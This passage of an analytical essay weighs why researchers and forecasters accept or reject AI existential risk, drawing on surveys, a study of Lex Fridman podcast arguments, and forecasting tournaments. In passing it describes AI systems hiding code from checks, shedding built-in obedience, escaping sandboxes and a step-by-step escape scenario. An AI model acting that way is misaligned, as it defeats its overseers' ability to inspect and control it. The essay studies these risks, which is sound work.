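O'Donovan and colleagues, who study science and technology at University College London, found the same asymmetry in a much larger survey. In the summer of 2024, they asked 4,260 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%. On a separate question, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Even among those who agreed, only 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared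 with 1% of those who disagreed.

This doesn't show that the researchers think existential risk is very unlikely. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction might still worry most about misinformation, because it is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues also didn't define AGI or give a date for it. But their conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology "rather than potential superintelligence" is too strong, given that half of the researchers called AGI inevitable. Many seem to expect very capable AI and to worry about what people will do with it.

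*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even researchers who took self-improving AI seriously often worried about what people would do, and the most common concerns were the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Many of the 182 people invited had written about self-improvement or been recommended by others, so the study is better evidence of how such researchers think than of how common their views are.

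### Unfamiliar or unpersuaded?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from disagreeing with them. Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard the name. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that 21% had "heard of" it.

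People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to be less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew the concept well or fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

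A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation, and ignorance may not cause even that much. People already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers know the terms from their work, which many of them probably chose because they were worried.

The correlation could also come from who chose to respond. If experts reply mostly when they know a lot about AI safety or are annoyed by it, people who are neither familiar nor sceptical would be missing, and the unfamiliar people who did reply would be more sceptical than unfamiliar experts in general. With a 10% response rate, this is a real possibility. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, refused to take part in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's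 perspective. Margaret Mitchell, an ethicist at Hugging Face, gave the article a more mundane reason, that she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work.

AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that drop-outs can't have changed the results much, because 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. That is a good answer about drop-outs, but it doesn't cover people who, like Dietterich, never start. In Field's survey, only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third. Self-selection can also have large effects. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience's median estimate of the risk was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Gates avoided mentioning AI safety in the interview invitations but still thought the very low response rate had favoured friendly people.

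Experts can also be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. Among Field's respondents, more than twice as many expected drives for self-preservation to emerge as knew the phrase "instrumental convergence" well. Thirty of the researchers Gates interviewed had never heard of AI alignment but accepted the argument for it during the conversation. This gives Field's explanation some support, since a few minutes of discussion apparently persuaded them. But people who had already heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument.

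O'Donovan and colleagues note that scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, and that social researchers have found this explanation flawed. The same caution applies to blaming ignorance when other experts disagree with safety researchers. The sceptical forecasters who spent eight weeks on the subject could state most of their opponents' best arguments but hardly changed their views.

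Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. The first text was an excerpt from Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, about alignment. The second was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

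Readers found Russell's text the most plausible. Answers shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that any text had an effect. Field takes this as a sign that the two outlooks are robust. It could equally mean that five minutes of reading is too little to change people's views, or that 87 people, about 22 for each of the four texts, are too few to detect anything but a large effect.

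Some unconvinced readers explained why, and mostly complained about the evidence. One objected to extrapolating from a graph and pointed out that Moore's law, which describes the shrinking of transistors, would eventually require impossibly small ones. Another wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Explaining instrumental convergence further probably wouldn't satisfy either of them.

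Longer conversations may have more effect. Five or six months after the interviews, 51% of the researchers told Gates that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. But there was no comparison group, and a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean they became more concerned.

### Optimism by default

Bensinger suspects that many researchers have no worked-out objection. In a 2022 survey of researchers who had recently published at two leading conferences, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Yet the field doesn't act as if half its members believed this. Bensinger thinks most of them implicitly assume that things will go well by default and that nothing needs to change until the evidence is overwhelming.

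Several habits could sustain this attitude. Researchers may think it is cautious to make forecasts that sound normal, whereas a cautious engineer designs a bridge for heavier traffic than anyone expects. They may be waiting for an unmistakable warning that never comes, or assume that AGI will resemble the systems they already work with. Extinction may also seem too abstract for them to think about it as they would about a danger to their own families.

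Bensinger thinks catastrophe is very likely, so he is not a neutral judge of why other people are calm. One reader suggested, more charitably, that many researchers give little weight to abstract arguments without supporting data, and that the probabilities they give in surveys aren't beliefs they act on. This resembles the strong sceptics' refusal to forecast. It is a considered position about evidence, even when held by someone who has never considered AI risk in detail.

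Some of the doubts researchers expressed in Gates's interviews may not be very firm. Thirty of the 97 researchers said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it might, in at least some cases later in the same conversation. If asked why they aren't worried about AI risk, such a person might sincerely answer that AGI is impossible or too far away. If they became convinced that it was near, they might start to worry or find another reason not to, and a one-time survey can't show which.

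## Arguments made on the Lex Fridman podcast

Field's respondents could only rate statements that someone else had written, whereas guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast choose their own reasons, in interviews that usually last two or three hours. For *Why They Disagree*, posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, three business-school researchers used language models to extract arguments about AI from almost every episode (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). They identify the points on which opposing guests disagree and count how many guests used each argument. The counts give a rough idea of how often optimists cite doubts about superintelligence.

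### Taking an argument apart

The study covers the podcast's first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two that the researchers couldn't obtain. Two language models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Each model then listed the guest's conclusions and supporting premises from the summaries. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and wrote the final one. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, typically with four to seven premises each.

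The models sorted the premises into five kinds. The examples below come from LeCun, Yampolskiy and Andreessen.

| Kind of premise | Example | Share left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Controlling superintelligence forever amounts to building a "perpetual safety machine" (Yampolskiy) | 39.7% |
| Present or past fact | New technologies have always led to countermeasures (LeCun) | 9.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 4.9% |
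| Cause | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages before they reach its owner (LeCun) | 32.3% |
| Value | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Andreessen) | 42.5% |

People often leave out a premise that their argument needs. For example, Yampolskiy said that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a bug. This counts against permanent safety only if nobody can write such software, so the models added the premise that nobody ever has and marked it as implicit. They added premises on the assumption that each guest meant the argument to be coherent, and about three quarters of the conclusions needed at least one. The method therefore captures some values and definitions that guests took for granted, but a model may also add a premise that the guest would have rejected.

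To check the extraction, two doctoral students worked through 30 of the summaries by hand and then judged the models' versions. In the first round, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. After further work on the system, both fully accepted 196 of 200. But the students started from the summaries, so they would have missed anything the models lost or distorted in summarising the interviews. For the later steps, which compare guests, Koçak and colleagues mostly report how often the models agreed.

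Those comparisons distinguish root disagreements from the ones that follow from them. For example, two people may disagree about whether to take an umbrella because they disagree about whether it will rain. The disagreement about rain is the root, because settling it would also settle the one about the umbrella. For every conflict between two guests, the models checked whether settling one of the other conflicts would make it disappear.

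### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun and Yampolskiy, who both appeared in 2024, disagree sharply about the risk. LeCun called one popular form of the fear that AI will escape control and kill us "preposterous". Fridman introduced Yampolskiy as someone who puts the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 99.99% or higher.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun says that superintelligence will arrive gradually and is "not going to be an event". He expects developers to build something about as clever as a cat, put guardrails on it, learn from its mistakes and work their way up. Many groups will be doing this at once, he says, so if one AI goes rogue, people can use well-behaved AIs against it. He compares this to the way jet engines became reliable, through decades of adjustment and without any general theory of jet engine safety. He also does not expect AI to want control,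 since orangutans, which are clever but not social, have no desire to dominate.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He accepts that developers may do a good job with the next few models, but argues that the systems will keep improving and eventually rewrite themselves, and can then store parts of their code where nobody checks. He says mathematical proofs can raise confidence in a program but never to 100%, partly because the software that checks the proof also needs checking. He also argues that humanity gets only one chance with superintelligence, unlike someone whose bank account is hacked, who can get a new card.

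The models found seven disagreements between the two arguments.

| Question | Kind | Root? |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? | Forecast | Yes |
| Can good AIs contain rogue ones, so that people recover from a failure? | Cause | Yes |
| Does the history of countermeasures apply to a risk with no second chance? | Fact | Yes |
| Can developers achieve lasting safety by improving guardrails step by step? | Cause | Follows from gradual progress |
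| Can developers reliably build in obedience? | Fact | Follows from gradual progress |
| Does making AI better also make it more controllable? | Cause | Follows from gradual progress |
| Is AI safety more like jet engines or perpetual motion? | Cause | Follows from gradual progress |

None of the seven is about whether superintelligence is possible. LeCun assumes that it will emerge and disputes only how. So this comparison counts against the claim that sceptics mainly doubt superintelligence, at least for LeCun, who is one of the best-known sceptics.

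The sorting into roots is less convincing. Yampolskiy worries about sudden jumps, and imagines a model that becomes superintelligent two months into a nine-month training run, before anyone tests it. But gradual progress wouldn't reassure him much. When Fridman suggested that everything might take decades instead of years, Yampolskiy said he could "go with that". He would still think that a system able to rewrite itself could remove any obedience its makers had built in, so disagreement about whether that obedience would last looks like a separate root.

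The other two roots both conflict with Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance, so they seem to be one disagreement. It may also be the most important one, because the two men agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Like Yampolskiy, LeCun doesn't expect a mathematical proof of safety. He said guardrails would sometimes fail and engineers would correct them, and he called it "ridiculous" to think that getting things slightly wrong would kill us. Engineers were able to make jet engines safe this way because people survived the early failures.

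A small calculation shows how much turns on this. If the chance of an unrecoverable failure is *p* every year, the chance of getting through a century is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

A yearly risk of 0.1% gives about a 90% chance of surviving a century, and a yearly risk of 1% gives about 37%. Nobody could guarantee safety in either case, so Yampolskiy's argument that guarantees are impossible doesn't by itself justify putting the chance of disaster at a figure like 99.99%. Reaching that figure within a century would take a yearly risk of about 9%. Over an unlimited period, however, any constant risk makes disaster almost certain, so LeCun's argument depends on the yearly risk continuing to fall as engineers learn. Yampolskiy expects failures to do more damage as systems become more capable.

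Yampolskiy also doubts that people learn much from accidents. Carlsmith expected early failures to act as warnings, but Yampolskiy compares them to vaccines. He argues that if an AI accident kills 12 people, everyone else will see that they themselves are fine and that smoking kills far more, and the research will continue.

### Designed or grown

Fridman read Yampolskiy a post in which LeCun argued that AI isn't a natural phenomenon and that people control its risks because they build it. Yampolskiy replied that this was true of older programs, whose rules engineers wrote by hand. He said that today's developers grow a model by giving it data and computing power, as a gardener waters a plant, and then test what it can do. He added that it can take years to discover even a model's basic abilities.

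Koçak and colleagues see this contrast between design and emergence as the main division in the debate about existential risk. Optimists tend to think of AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate, while pessimists think of it as a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw.

Yampolskiy has the better argument about current systems, and LeCun partly agreed, saying in the same interview that large language models are "not controllable". LeCun put his trust in a different design, "objective-driven" AI, which would choose its actions by optimising an explicit objective that includes guardrails such as obeying humans. He said this still needed several breakthroughs, so his argument from design is mostly about the AI he hopes people will build.

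This makes his doubt about current methods more important than it appears in the list of seven disagreements. If a superintelligence built to his design arrived tomorrow, he would have been wrong about the date but could keep most of his reasons for not worrying. If it came from a language model, he could also no longer rely on the guardrails in his design. He could still argue that it had no evolved wish to dominate and that other AIs could restrain it, but his case would depend much more on those arguments.

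An explicit objective might not be enough, since the agent that put a bucket over its head also had one. LeCun would reply that its designers found the mistake and could fix it, which again raises the question of whether designers would always get a second chance.

### LeCun's more recent statements

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which works on "world models", systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of an action. His doubts about language models have become more prominent. In 2025 he qualified a widely reported remark that they were a dead end. In a conversation summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he explained that they are useful, but a dead end for anyone seeking human-level AI or superintelligence. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence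 "complete BS". AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion on the bet that a different approach is needed, so he now has a commercial interest in this view, although he already held it at Meta.

French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun called language models superhuman at translation and some coding, but insisted that they offer no path to human-level intelligence. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that when he was asked at a summit in India whether superintelligence would come in the near term, he answered "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime.

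By September 2026 he was using the limits of language models as an argument against the danger itself. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes a lecture in Paris in which he said language models were too limited to lead to humanlike intelligence, and concludes that he and Amodei now disagree about the technology as well as the risk. In Seoul the following month he said that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity. He thinks it mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. Because he makes an exception for mathematics, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't surprise him much.

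LeCun still makes his older arguments. According to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), he told the Seoul audience that AI will evolve gradually across many fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and take over, and he again compared AI safety to building jets. He added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Fine-tuning gives him a partial reply if a language model does become superintelligent, but preventing dangerous answers achieves less than controlling what an agent does.

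Forlini (2026) interviewed LeCun in the same month for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that in this interview LeCun blamed recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test AI. On this view, the remedy is better engineering. Yampolskiy could answer that nobody designed the agents to break out. Both descriptions fit the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, and people recovered from it, as both men would expect with systems this weak.

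LeCun therefore holds several of the doubts that people express by saying they don't believe in superintelligence. He thinks that current methods won't produce it, that it is far off and that it needn't be dangerous. He also told Fridman, much as Pinker argues, that nobody can rank two minds on a single scale. But he made such comparisons himself in the same interview, describing a future AI as clever as a cat and an assistant at least as smart as its attacker, so his rejection of existential risk depends little on this last doubt.

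### What the disagreements are about

Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 concern existential risk, of which 106 are pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different person gives 9,182 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as inconsistent with each other in 7,526 of these pairs (82%).

The models then looked for the premises that clashed. Guests state far more facts than forecasts, so clashes over facts would be common even if disagreements fell on premises at random. Koçak and colleagues therefore compare each kind of premise's share of the root disagreements with a baseline, its share of all the premises in the two arguments. For LeCun and Yampolskiy, facts made up 12 of the 23 premises, a baseline of 52%, but only one of the three root disagreements, or 33%.

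The averages across all pairs show the same pattern.

| Kind of premise | Baseline | Share of root disagreements | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

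The intervals are wide for a study with thousands of pairs because the pairs reuse the same 193 arguments. Even so, the guests clearly disagree more about how AI will develop and what it will cause than about the present state of the world. They seldom disagree about whether extinction would be bad, which fits the results from the forecasters who argued for eight weeks. The method can detect conflicts of value, since it traces 30% of the root disagreements about AI companionship to them.

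These percentages don't test the claim directly, because forecasts can concern different steps of the chain. "Superintelligence won't arrive this century" is about the first steps, while "governments will act in time" is about a later one. Disputes about causes could likewise concern self-improvement, motives or weapons.

Some disagreements also don't fit any of the five kinds well. Andreessen argues that predictions of doom have no testable content, so they resemble religion more than science. He also calls them contradictory because they assume an AI powerful enough to destroy the world but so limited that a coding error or a badly worded instruction could make it go wrong. The study compares him with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who describes a step-by-step escape in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches a less closely watched computer and improves itself there.

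The dispute over testability is about what counts as evidence, but the models class it as a disagreement about facts. Koçak and colleagues admit that their scheme has no separate category for such disputes. Andreessen's objection resembles the strong sceptics' refusal to forecast, and developing a more capable AI wouldn't necessarily resolve it.

### How often optimists doubted superintelligence

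The appendix's catalogue of the guests' arguments is more direct evidence. The models grouped the optimistic chains of reasoning about existential risk into 38 arguments. The table lists every argument with at least four chains.

| Optimistic argument | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | 10 |
| The danger is human misuse, since AI has no will of its own | 8 | 8 |
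| AI is designed, so it lacks the evolved drives that would make it a threat | 6 | 5 |
| Superintelligence would help to solve other existential threats | 6 | 5 |
| Other catastrophes deserve attention first | 5 | 5 |
| A truly intelligent system wouldn't pursue one goal single-mindedly | 4 | 4 |
| Human oversight and safeguards can manage the risk | 4 | 4 |
| The real risk is that AI amplifies social and economic harms | 4 | 4 |
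| AI can carry life and the human legacy beyond Earth | 4 | 4 |
| Fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and distracts from real problems | 4 | 4 |

Doubt about superintelligence is the most common of the 38 arguments, which gives some support to the claim that it is the main reason people reject AI existential risk. But it accounts for only ten of the 101 entries, or about a tenth. The entries outnumber the 87 optimistic conclusions, presumably because some conclusions rest on several arguments. The doubt is also only about methods and timing, namely that current AI is narrow and that general intelligence may need major breakthroughs.

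Two more entries in the catalogue are arguments that the risk is too distant to be urgent, which brings the total to 12. Another six are arguments that AI can't improve itself explosively or take over quickly, because of bottlenecks, the time it takes to build data centres or the unpredictability of complex systems. A generous count could also include the nine entries about other catastrophes and social harms, where an AI takeover is described in passing as speculative or distant. Doubt about the arrival or speed of superintelligence therefore accounts for 12% to 27% of the entries, depending on which are counted.

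About 16 entries concern what AI would want. Besides the arguments about evolved drives and single-minded goals, some guests said an advanced AI would be curious about humans or lose interest in them. On this question, the two sides directly contradict each other. The most common pessimistic argument, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. This argument often includes instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on evolution, so the argument that designed AI lacks evolved drives doesn't rebut it.

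Some optimists rely on superintelligence in their arguments. In roughly 19 entries, speakers assume very advanced AI, at least for the sake of argument, and argue that it would be wise, friendly, indifferent or useful against other dangers. Speakers doubt its arrival or speed in about as many entries, excluding passing mentions.

The ranking depends on how finely the models divided the arguments. They put doubt about near-term superintelligence into one large group but split arguments about motives and control into 12 smaller ones. Koçak and colleagues also sorted the 38 arguments by hand under five broad questions. In that grouping, motives, alignment and control come first with 29 entries, followed by the speed of progress with 21.

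People can also be optimistic about AI without being sceptical of the risk. One guest said that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, which is no reason to think it unlikely. The hope that AI will carry life to other planets even if biological humans die out is no reason either. That hope belongs to a group of 20 entries about AI as humanity's protector or successor. Without that group, doubt about superintelligence would make up between 15% and 33% of the remaining entries.

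The counts also depend on whom Fridman invited and what he asked. His guests include many researchers and technology executives, and someone who had never thought about AI risk would have little to say about it. A guest who never mentioned timing may still think superintelligence is centuries away. The reasons guests gave in public also may not be the ones that convinced them.

The interview dates also matter, because a guest who saw no path to superintelligence in 2019 was judging much weaker systems than today's. Across all topics, the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic were about 47% higher after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This could mean that guests grew more worried as AI improved, or that Fridman invited more guests who were already worried. The catalogue doesn't give dates for the ten people who saw no near-term path, so it's unclear how many of them would say the same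 today.

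## What happened when forecasts came due

Fridman's guests seldom attached a date and a probability to their doubts, so the podcast can't show how each of them reacted as AI improved. If people reject AI existential risk mainly because they doubt that AI will become very capable, progress that beats their expectations should make them more worried. This can be tested with forecasters, because they wrote their expectations down and AI has repeatedly exceeded them since 2022.

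### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular threats, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. (The institute later chose the sceptics for its eight-week exercise from this group.) They worked in teams, made forecasts for dates up to 2100 and tried to change one another's minds. The institute could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so it rewarded persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of smaller, earlier events, and good guesses about what other participants would say.

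A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. Rosenberg and colleagues give the median forecasts for AI.

| Caused by AI, by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

A follow-up survey came close to the removal test. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median forecast for extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, a result Alexander quotes in his 2023 discussion of the tournament on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters in that survey gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance. The definition of AGI was demanding, requiring cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation of the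 world.

So they did doubt AGI, and assuming it raised their estimate from 0.38% to 1%. On a logarithmic scale, that covers a little under half the distance to the AI experts' estimate, which was 3% without any such assumption. Even this overstates how much of the gap comes from doubt about AGI, because the experts would presumably have raised their own estimate if they had made the same assumption.

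Alexander also quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried than most. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century was about how powerful AI would become. He recalled that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, but he met only some of the participants, and the institute says its experts included well-published AI researchers.

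The tournament had no question about superintelligence. Alexander suspected that forecasters were about evenly split on whether it would follow AGI. He thought this could explain why superforecasters gave a low probability of an AI catastrophe, but not why they gave a much lower one for extinction. They must also have expected many people to survive such a catastrophe.

### Four surprises about AI

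By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

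| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected AI to win its first Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but it won one in 2025.

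The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, though not well. On green technology, both groups overestimated progress, the experts by more. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable energy cost $7.50 in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000.

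The superforecasters' caution about new technology therefore made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of the educated public, but as individuals they did not beat an algorithm that predicted no change. The algorithm did well because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly.

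Predictions of rapid change usually fail, so people who distrust predictions of rapid AI progress for that reason are relying on a good general rule, but that rule has worked badly for AI.

### What three years can show about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. One reason may be that the accuracy scores also cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, so someone could score well while badly misjudging AI.

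The resolved AI questions also bear on only part of the argument for existential risk. An AI winning a gold medal ten years earlier than forecast is good evidence that the forecaster expected AI to improve too slowly, but weak evidence about what an AI would want or whether people could correct it. Even if these misses made the median superforecaster certain that AGI would exist by 2070, their own earlier answer implies that their estimate of extinction risk should rise only to 1%, a third of the experts' figure.

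Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle the matter either. If humanity survives, someone who put the risk of extinction at 0.38% will have given survival a 99.62% chance, and someone who put it at 3% will have given survival 97%. Survival would therefore favour the first forecast by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. If he does, superforecasters will have been wrong about capability again, by more than before.

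The participants don't seem to have changed their minds quickly. The institute contacted a few of them again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts. But Alexander reports that the estimate for an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had risen from 6% to 15% in about a year. He suspects that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about existential risk. If he is right, the difference makes sense, because news that superintelligence may be closer should raise the risk estimates of people who think it would be dangerous more than those of people who think it would be safe.

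### What the expert panel expects

In June 2025 the institute began a larger and more regular survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who make new forecasts every month. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Narayanan, who expects AI to be a normal technology, co-wrote the paper.

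The institute originally misreported one of the survey's first results. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what share of panellists would later choose each scenario as the closest to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the институte reported as a 23% chance that it would happen. But someone certain that progress will be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording. A critique whose title begins *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* adds that respondents couldn't reject all three scenarios.

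Expectations have risen since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the first wave of its survey, from the summer of 2025, with the eighth, from April and May 2026. In both waves, respondents rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

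These changes are modest. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a level. The changes also don't show directly that people expect AGI sooner, because the panel first answered the AGI question in wave 8. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that it exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

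The superforecasters' two answers together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (0.8 × 0.5). In 2022, superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070. The earlier definition was stricter and the people may differ, so not all of the increase is a change of mind, but some of it probably is. Superforecasters now expect AGI three years earlier than experts do, whereas in 2022 they expected an AI to win Olympiad gold five years later than experts did.

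Even the newer forecasts appear to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Wave 8 included a question on METR's measure of that progress, the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, METR reported a little over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In mathematics, the median expert in the first waves gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI had done so by late 2026.

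### Did the risk estimates rise too?

Wave 9, from May and June 2026, included a question about a catastrophe of the same size as in the tournament, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimates under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

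| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Capability clearly matters to these experts, since their estimate for 2100 is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. The effect of superintelligence itself on their estimate could be larger, because the slow scenario describes progress only to 2030, which leaves 70 years for superintelligence to arrive, and the rapid scenario doesn't include AI that far exceeds the best humans. But even if AI equals or beats the best humans within four years, the median expert gives a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe of this size. Doubt about capability can't explain that much confidence. Some of the experts expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before so many people died.

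It is unclear whether people came to expect more of AI without becoming more worried, because there are no earlier answers from the same panel to compare with the wave 9 figures. The nearest comparison is with the AI experts of 2022, who gave a catastrophe of this size a 12% chance. The 2026 estimates are no higher. But the 2022 experts included people who study existential risk for a living, while many of the 2026 panel are economists or policy specialists, so worry could easily have risen without showing up in this comparison.

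An increase might also be too small to notice. Imagine an expert who accepts the estimates in the table, considers only those two scenarios, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%. The risk by 2100 goes from

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

to

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%

This expert has doubled their probability of rapid progress, but their overall estimate has risen by only 1.6 percentage points, a change that would be hard to detect in most surveys.

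Comparing the three groups is more revealing.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time (median year) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| By 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share who expect AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

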